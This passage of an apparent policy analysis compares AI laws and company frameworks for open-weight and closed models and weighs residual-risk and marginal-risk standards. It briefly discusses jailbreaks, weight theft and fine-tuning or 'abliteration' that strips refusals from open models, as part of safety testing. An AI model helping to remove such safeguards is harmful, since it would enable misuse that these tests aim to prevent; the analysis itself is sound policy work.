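The bill would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Companies that disobeyed an emergency order could pay up to $10 million per violation per day. For an open-weight model, such an order would be useful mainly before publication.

PolicyRisk also lists stolen weights among the critical safety incidents that the bill defines. The theft of a closed model's weights could therefore trigger a report, while an open developer can publish the same kind of file. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, because a developer that publishes weights has had the chance to test them for public release, whereas one whose weights are stolen may not have.

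The bill may change considerably. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking it and might continue without Obernolte. Her version would override only state AI laws weaker than the federal law.

The effect of a shutdown duty on open developers depends on whether it covers copies they don't control. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes an AI Kill Switch Act that Representative Ted Lieu plans to push for, which would require companies to keep a technical means of shutting down their AI systems. A closed provider already has one. If "their" systems included every copy of a published model, no open developer could comply, and the Act would in effect ban publishing weights. If the term covered only systems the company runs itself, an open developer could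 comply easily, but copies run by others would stay in operation.

Crowell & Moring also describe Senator Mark Warner's proposed SAFE AI Act, which would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology lead the testing of models and would prohibit software meant to bypass AI safety controls. Depending on the final text, this prohibition could apply to tools that remove refusals from open-weight models. In that case, the Act would put a duty on people who modify models, whom most of the other proposals do not cover. Unless the law made an exception, the prohibition could also apply to researchers who use such tools to test safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

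S. 2938, a bill from 2025, would require developers of the largest models to take part in a federal testing programme. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the bill would forbid developers to deploy a model unless they complied, and would count open-source release as deployment. The bill's text on Congress.wiki defines a developer to include anyone who substantially modifies a covered system.

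Senate leaders have been negotiating another bill. It would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block unsafe releases, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, so it was unclear how the bill would treat open weights.

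### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. This threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and well above the amount used to train Llama 3.1 405B. A covered developer must publish a report when it releases a new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, it must also publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk.

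The law has no exemption for open weights. Its definition of deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy, so a developer that publishes weights has the same reporting duties as one that opens a service. A small organisation that modifies the model is unlikely to be covered, because coverage depends on how much computing power the developer itself has used.

SB 53 doesn't require an open developer to exercise control it has given up. The plan must explain how the developer protects its unreleased weights, and this duty ends when the weights are published. An open developer must also report incidents, but it doesn't have to monitor every copy of its model to find them. It will therefore have fewer incidents to report than a closed provider of a similar model, and the state shouldn't take this as a sign that the open model is safer.

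New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely follows California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in the spring of 2026. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, SB 315 differs from the California and New York laws mainly in requiring independent audits. An auditor can check the tests that any developer, open or closed, runs before releasing a model, but will find much less to check after release if the model is open.

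### China's rules

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have applied since August 2023 to anyone who offers such a service to the public in mainland China, including through an API. Özcan and colleagues note that the measures cover both open and closed models.

The measures require the company that runs the service to deal with illegal content, restrict or cut off users who break the law, and keep records. If the service could influence public opinion, the company must also complete a security assessment and register its algorithm. Moonshot has these duties when it runs Kimi for the Chinese public, and so does another company that offers Kimi to the public on its own servers. All of these duties require control over a running service.

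China's generative AI measures don't clearly treat publishing a model's weights as providing a service. They also exclude companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. Someone who runs a private copy therefore has no provider's duties, although other Chinese laws still apply. Similarly, labelling rules from September 2025 require services to mark AI-generated content, but someone with a private copy can leave the marks out.

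China has some influence over open models before they reach the public. Under a 2024 technical document, services that build on another company's foundation model are supposed to use one registered with the authorities. A developer that wants Chinese companies to build services on its model therefore has a reason to register it, even if it only publishes the weights.

Özcan and colleagues found in 2025 that the Interim Measures dealt mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with the dangers particular to advanced AI. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which experts revised in September 2025 under the guidance of the country's internet regulator, is broader. It warns that flaws in an open foundation model can spread to the products built on it. But the framework is only guidance, so a court couldn't punish a developer under it for publishing weights without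 testing them.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | Status | Whom it binds | Whether release type matters | Duties that need control after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ordinary general-purpose models | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Providers; modifiers that use a third of the original compute | Yes: open models are exempt from some documentation | Withdrawal or recall, if the Commission orders it |
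| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | As above | As above | No exemption for open models | Tracking incidents; withdrawal or recall |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Manufacturers, including some modifiers | Free software outside commercial activity is exempt | Safety updates, only while within the manufacturer's control |
| US executive order and testing framework | Voluntary | No developer | Reports agree that open-weight models are exempt | None |
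| White House accord | Voluntary | Six signatories, by their own promise | No | Monitoring during deployment |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | In force; from January 2027 | Developers of very large models | No | None in full, though logs make incidents easier to find |
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed by the legislature | Developers of frontier models | No exemption reported | Audits find less to check once weights are public |
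| American AI Security Act | Proposal | Developers of covered models | Not settled by the published summaries | Review after modification, if others make the change |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposal, under revision | Large developers of frontier models | Not settled by the published summaries | Emergency suspension |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposal | Companies with covered AI systems | Depends on whether private copies count | Shutdown |
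| China's Interim Measures | In force | Companies that offer public services in mainland China | No, once somebody runs the model as a service | Removing content, restricting users and keeping records |

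## What a safety standard for both kinds of developer would have to measure

Few of the laws and programmes above limit how dangerous a model may be when its developer releases it. They mostly direct developers to test models, report incidents and publish plans. A common standard for open and closed developers could require the same safeguards of everyone. It could instead limit residual risk, the risk that remains after counting only reliable safeguards, and let each developer decide how to stay within the limit.

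### Requiring the same safeguards

Suppose a law required every developer to log requests, filter answers and ban customers who misused its model. An inspector could check compliance fairly easily by reading the logs and sending test requests. A closed developer could comply for as long as it ran the service. An open developer could comply on its own service but not on copies that others run privately, so a law that covered every copy would in effect prohibit publishing weights.

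Lawmakers could exempt open-weight models, but the developers of those models might then do nothing to make up for the missing safeguards. Uniform rules can also work badly for closed developers. If every developer had to remove advanced virology from its training data, Anthropic couldn't offer that knowledge to vetted laboratories through a service it monitors.

Requiring a safeguard doesn't guarantee that it works. In FAR.AI's tests, Grok 4.5 was much easier to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, but an inspector who only checked whether xAI and OpenAI had filters might pass both.

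Uniform rules make more sense for companies that host models for others, since someone defrauded with a model's help has little reason to care who trained it. But rules for hosts don't help a regulator decide whether a developer should publish a model's weights.

### Setting the same limit on residual risk

In a hypothetical test of hazardous tasks, regulators allow a score of at most 50%. One model scores 20% with its safeguards on, because it refuses most of the tasks, and 70% with them off. Whether it passes depends on whether the developer releases it in a way that lets users remove the safeguards.

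| Release | Score that counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, while the safeguards hold | 20% | Passes |
| Closed, once attackers have a full jailbreak or the weights | About 70% | Fails |
| Open-weight, original version | At least 70% | Fails |
| Open-weight, trained on filtered data, after worst-case fine-tuning | 35% | Passes |

The closed developer has to show that attackers can't easily get from 20% to 70%, so the regulator must decide how much effort to assume attackers will make. Judging by FAR.AI's cost estimates, if the standard assumed an attacker with $1,000 to spend, a service with safeguards as weak as Grok 4.5's might fail and one with safeguards as strong as Claude Fable 5's might pass. The developer would have to repeat the test as people found new jailbreaks. If its service failed, it could improve its filters and try again.

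The closed developer must also protect the weights, because a thief could run the model without any filters. If the chance of theft were 5% a year, it would be about 14% over three years, and the regulator would have to judge whether that was low enough. A thief might keep the weights secret, so that fewer people had them than if they were published, but the closed developer can't count on that. A regulator can't rely on companies' promises about security either. The November 2025 update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study of how well AI companies had kept their voluntary commitments, which found that they did worst on protecting weights.

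The open developer can't count the 20% score, because users can remove the refusals. It has to have people fine-tune the model to make it as dangerous as they can, then test the result. The original version fails this test, so the developer trains another version on filtered data, and that one scores only 35% after the same attack. A closed developer could also use this version, and would then depend much less on its filters.

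Both developers face the same limit, but the closed developer must keep showing that its service is secure, while the open developer needs strong evidence before it publishes the model.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), a team from Concordia AI (a Chinese safety organisation) and Z.ai, warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that tests can make safeguards look more durable than they are. They add that estimates of residual risk are less certain for open-weight models than for models behind a controlled service. A regulator could allow for this by adding a margin to test scores. If a better attacker might add ten points, the filtered version's score would rise from 35% to 45% and still pass, but a version that scored 42% in the test would rise to 52% and fail.

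Tse and colleagues also recommend lower capability thresholds for open-weight models. Much of the difference comes from what the testers measure rather than from a stricter standard for open developers. With safeguards on, the open and closed releases of the invented model both score 20%, so a regulator who used that figure would need a lower limit for the open one. A regulator who tests the open release after worst-case fine-tuning can use the same 50% limit for both, though the open release still needs a wider margin for error.

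### Turning a test score into a risk

The risk of a model causing a disaster depends on its abilities, who uses it, under what conditions, and how well society can defend itself, so a 50% score on hazardous tasks doesn't mean a 50% chance of disaster. Tse and colleagues consider all of these factors together.

Possible attackers can be divided into four groups. Ordinary users rely on published jailbreaks, while skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine. Professional teams can fully retrain a model and build tools around it. The best-equipped attackers have money, data and computing power comparable to the developer's. Ordinary users aren't limited to their own abilities, because a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and upload the result for everyone. Tests should therefore assume the most capable attacker who is likely to share the altered model.

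How capable a model can acceptably be depends on society's defences. A model that helps design a virus is less dangerous if companies that make DNA check their orders for dangerous sequences. Tse and colleagues argue that the same model could therefore be acceptable in a well-prepared society and unacceptable in a less prepared one. This is reasonable in principle but hard to apply to open-weight models, which become available in every society at once. A regulator in a country with strong cyber defences might approve a model that criminals then use against hospitals in a poorer country.

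The framework also has no formula for combining these considerations. It recommends judging them together, so two careful regulators could reach different answers about the same model.

The same difficulty affects proposals for American law. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes a federal safety framework with a stronger role for CAISI. In response, the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that no agreed methods exist for evaluating even cyber or biological capability. The blueprint would have CAISI develop these methods later, together with the companies it evaluates. It also leaves "severe risk" undefined, although several of its provisions depend on the term. The institute compares this with a 2022 American cyber incident reporting law that still had no settled definition of the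 incidents it covers after four years.

Even an agreed test can stop being useful as models improve. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a biology test that OpenAI used before releasing gpt-oss. The best models, both open and closed, scored within five percentage points of human experts' estimated performance. Once scores are that close, a regulator needs harder tasks to tell which model would help an attacker more.

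These problems are a serious objection to a limit on residual risk. An inspector can see whether a company keeps logs, but may be unable to tell whether 35% is a good estimate of what an attacker could achieve. The advantage of such a limit is that the estimate concerns the danger itself, whereas a company can keep perfect logs without stopping any attackers.

### Comparing a model with what is already available

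*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposes measuring marginal risk, which is how much an open-weight model adds to the risk of misuse already posed by closed models and older technology such as web search. If anyone can already find some information in an encyclopaedia, a model that repeats it adds little risk.

The analysis has six steps. The analyst describes the threat, including who might carry it out, and then assesses the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The analyst next examines the evidence that open models add to the risk, and how easily people could defend against the added risk. Finally, the analyst states the uncertainties and assumptions.

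When Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found six of the analyses incomplete. For example, a study might show that a model could write a fraudulent email but not address how much spam filters would help. The dangers could still be real, but the studies didn't show how much open models added to them.

The method gave very different results for two kinds of misuse. Open image models added considerably to the problem of fake sexual images, because people could adapt them to make pictures of a particular person and run them on an ordinary laptop. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but that took more skill. Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk to be low for finding software flaws, because attackers already had automatic tools and nobody had shown that criminals were successfully using open models for this.

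The second finding dates from February 2024, long before models such as GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks. Kapoor and colleagues expected the risk to change as models improved, and they based their conclusion on the assumption that defenders would continue to have better tools than attackers. The same analysis might well produce a different answer today.

Measuring marginal risk works better than a fixed limit when a similar model is already available. Suppose a published model already scores 70% on the hypothetical test of hazardous capabilities. A second model with the same score would fail the 50% limit, but blocking its release would prevent little harm, because attackers could use the first model. It would also deny businesses and researchers a useful model.

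Releasing a new model can give many more people access to an ability even if the model scores the same as an existing one. The existing model might need eight expensive processors, for example, while the new one runs on a laptop.

The result also depends on what the new model is compared with. It may add a great deal to what people can do with a search engine but almost nothing to what they can do with the best closed model when that model's safeguards are off. Kapoor and colleagues allow comparisons with several alternatives, including the same model released only as a service. A regulator would have to fix the comparison in advance, or developers could choose the one that made their model look safest.

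A more fundamental objection is that risk can build up gradually, as Wallace and colleagues warned, because each release changes the baseline for the next. Suppose a regulator lets a developer publish a model if it scores no more than five points above the best existing open-weight model. Starting from 35%, four developers could in turn publish models that score 40%, 45%, 50% and 55%. Each passes, but the last might exceed the limit the regulator would have set at the start. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same warning, and Özcan and colleagues call OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with existing models "a moving target".

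One remedy is to keep comparing new models with those available on a fixed date. In the example, this would amount to a fixed limit of 40%, which would ignore improvements in defence. If software companies have fixed most of the flaws that a model can find, a score of 55% may be less dangerous than 45% was two years earlier. A better rule would let the limit rise when there is evidence that defences have improved, but not merely because another developer has published a more dangerous model.

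Kapoor and colleagues say their method isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. It doesn't weigh the benefits of release against the added risk, and it can't account for dangers nobody has thought of. It is still useful for showing what a refusal would achieve, which a fixed limit leaves out.

### Tiers between full release and none

A model that fails the test for open release could still be useful to some people. Özcan and colleagues, at the Centre for Future Generations, propose a tiered system in which developers open a model further as they provide better evidence that it is safe. Most models could remain freely available. For a dangerous model with clear scientific value, researchers might have to apply for approval to download the weights, much as they do for genetic data from the UK Biobank. Others could work with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they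 can run experiments without receiving the weights.

Under one proposal, government AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and testing methods. Developers could also make a safety case, a structured argument that states a claim about safety and the evidence for it. If no tier of access were safe enough, the developer would not release the model, even if this left most of the world without access.

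Tse and colleagues use three zones:

| Zone | Decision | Invented model |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Publish the weights, if the risk is acceptable even after tampering | The filtered version, at 35% |
| Yellow | Release in stages, or only to approved users or through a service | The original version, if the safeguards on access are strong enough |
| Red | Suspend the release | The original version, if they are not |

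The yellow zone is the hardest to apply to open weights, because the regulator would have to trust every approved user not to leak them. Vetting also takes time and money, and can exclude small laboratories. A sandbox avoids handing over the weights, but users lose some of the benefits of having them, such as keeping confidential data on their own machines.

Tse and colleagues cite Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 as a practical example. But Z.ai helped write the framework, and the document doesn't specify a test result that would have stopped the release. If a model moves into the red zone after release, developers can only try to limit the damage.

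### How company frameworks treat open release

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to publish frameworks that set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. According to *International AI Safety Report 2025*, at least 12 companies had published or announced such frameworks by November 2025. Many of the measures were voluntary, and companies often left their risk thresholds implicit.

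| Company | Signed in Seoul | Framework and its treatment of release type |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | Same risk levels for every release; compares models with available open-weight ones |
| Meta | Yes | Highest level depends on whether a model "uniquely" enables a threat |
| OpenAI | Yes | Same capability levels; applied them to a deliberately altered gpt-oss |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Links dangerous abilities to stronger protection of the weights |
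| Anthropic | Yes | Written for closed models, with rules for protecting the weights |
| Mistral | Yes | Only a framework for filtering inputs when Özcan and colleagues looked in 2025 |
| Z.ai, then called Zhipu | Yes | Joint framework with Concordia AI, written for open-weight models |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot | No | None apparent |

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, last revised in February 2026, rates dangerous abilities as low, medium, high or critical. Microsoft can deploy a model only if its rating after safeguards is low or medium, and promises to pause development and deployment if it can't reduce the risk enough. The framework has no separate rule for publishing weights. The safeguards it lists include refusal training and monitoring for abuse, which someone running an open-weight model privately can remove or avoid. Microsoft would have to leave these out when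 calculating such a model's final rating.

Under one of its definitions, a model can count as low risk for chemical and biological weapons if it doesn't respond to questions about them, though an abliterated version might. Microsoft would probably discover this, because it fine-tunes models to find out what they can do, but a regulator shouldn't copy the definition into a standard for open weights.

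Meta's 2025 framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), assigns a model to the critical level if the model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario. This definition depends on marginal risk, so the critical level becomes harder to reach as other public models gain the same abilities. The lower levels depend on how much help the model gives. According to Özcan and colleagues, Meta then released Llama 4 with open weights and no public assessment against the framework, which didn't commit the company to publishing one.

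OpenAI came closest to applying one limit to open and closed releases when it tested an altered gpt-oss against the capability level it uses for closed models. But its 2025 Preparedness Framework allowed it, under certain conditions, to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The objection to a moving comparison also applies to this clause.

Because each company runs its own tests, outsiders can't easily compare the results. In May 2025, Anthropic put stronger protections on Claude Opus 4 because it might help with weapons. Özcan and colleagues point out that DeepSeek updated its open-weight R1 that month, and that the new version scored higher than Opus 4 on a combination of general benchmarks. R1 may still have been worse at dangerous biology, which those benchmarks didn't measure. A common test would have shown whether Anthropic was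 too cautious, DeepSeek was too careless, or neither.

### What the companies want

In the letter that Microsoft published in July 2026, the signatories urge governments to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They support rigorous testing, but want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". They object to the assumption that closed models are safer by default, since these can also be breached or misused. In the invented example, a closed model with stolen weights fails the limit while a well-filtered open model passes, which supports their objection. But waiting for demonstrated harm is a poor rule for publishing weights, because nobody can withdraw an open model after it causes harm.

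In the reply that Anthropic published, Dario Amodei asks for mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. He would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He argues that tests should settle whether open models are more dangerous and whether developers can reduce the danger. He also sees little point in stopping American businesses from using Chinese models, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to use them for crime.

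OpenAI signed the July letter and called for mandatory federal rules in September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) argues on the company's behalf that duties should depend on a model's capabilities and apply only to the few well-funded frontier laboratories. He doesn't want the rules to become "open-weights policy by another name". But he wants to require developers to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that violates what people intended. This duty could restrict open weights without mentioning them, unless the eventual law limited it to the developer's own servers.

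The signatories, Amodei and Lehane all support testing and the continued existence of open models, so their positions are closer than they appear in the public argument. They differ more over what should happen before the evidence is clear. The signatories lean towards allowing release, while Amodei thinks wide access could easily help attackers more than defenders.

A neutral test could still affect open developers more. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* notes that Anthropic supports open models without dangerous capabilities, although the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If that forecast is right, a strict limit could stop the strongest open releases while letting similar closed models continue. This would be justified if the remaining risks differed that much, but open developers have good reason to care where regulators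 set the limit.

The essay favors waiting over banning open weights now. It predicts that hacking will cause limited damage at first, that governments will then act quickly, and that AI will make biological attacks slightly more effective before it makes them much more effective. If so, the small steps that cause problems for marginal risk would also provide a warning. But the essay acknowledges that biological attacks are rare and AI is improving fast, so a model may be able to help with a large attack before any small one has happened.

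Each company also has a commercial reason for its position. Anthropic would gain if tests kept strong free competitors off the market. It also supports tighter limits on chip sales to China, which would slow some of those competitors. Chip companies such as Nvidia and AMD signed the July letter, as did hosts such as Fireworks and Together AI. OpenAI, Google and Mistral have both open and closed models to protect. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that a company asking for regulation is usually asking for a particular kind. A regulator can reduce the influence of these interests by choosing the tests and testers itself.

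### The cost to small developers

A demanding safety test could cost a small developer more than training its model. A university with a training budget of $200,000 couldn't afford a worst-case test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, so it would probably keep its model private or not build it.

Amodei and Lehane would both exempt developers of less capable models, but someone would have to determine which models qualify. Microsoft first tests general abilities such as reasoning and programming, and examines dangerous abilities in depth only if a model does very well. A regulator could use a similar screen to spare most small developers the expensive in-depth testing.

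Tests of general ability could miss a small model trained specifically on virology, because it might be poor at programming and still give dangerous advice. Microsoft plans to move towards screening more directly for dangerous abilities. A small developer might only need to run a short biology test, followed by a cheap fine-tuning attack like those in *Deep Ignorance*.

An exemption should depend on what a model can do rather than on how far it trails the frontier. An open-weight model that scores 70% on the invented test is above the 50% limit, even if the best closed model scores 95%. Tse and colleagues recommend lighter checks for models well below the frontier, and Lehane would exempt researchers who work nowhere near it. Both ideas are sensible while only the best models are dangerous, but they make less sense each year as cheaper models gain abilities that once worried regulators.

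### Releases from countries outside the standard

A national standard can't stop people from downloading a model published in another country. The July letter and Lehane warn that badly designed rules could drive innovation overseas. The country with the standard would then lose some of its industry and still face attackers using models published abroad.

A national standard can still be useful. Suppose five developers could publish a model above the limit, and each has a 30% chance of doing so within a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is about 83%. If a standard stops three of them, the chance falls to 51%. Defenders would probably gain time, but less if one of the three moved abroad. The estimate also assumes that no weights leak.

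Which developers the standard covers matters more than how many. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, so an American standard that didn't bind them would have less effect on open releases than on closed ones. In the reply published by Anthropic, Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include China. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible because it would serve China's interests too.

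The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai, a leading Chinese developer, is modest evidence that a shared standard is possible, because it supports worst-case testing and suspending releases that are too dangerous. But it is not binding, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot did not help write it. Governments would also need a way to check each other's results before a developer published the weights.
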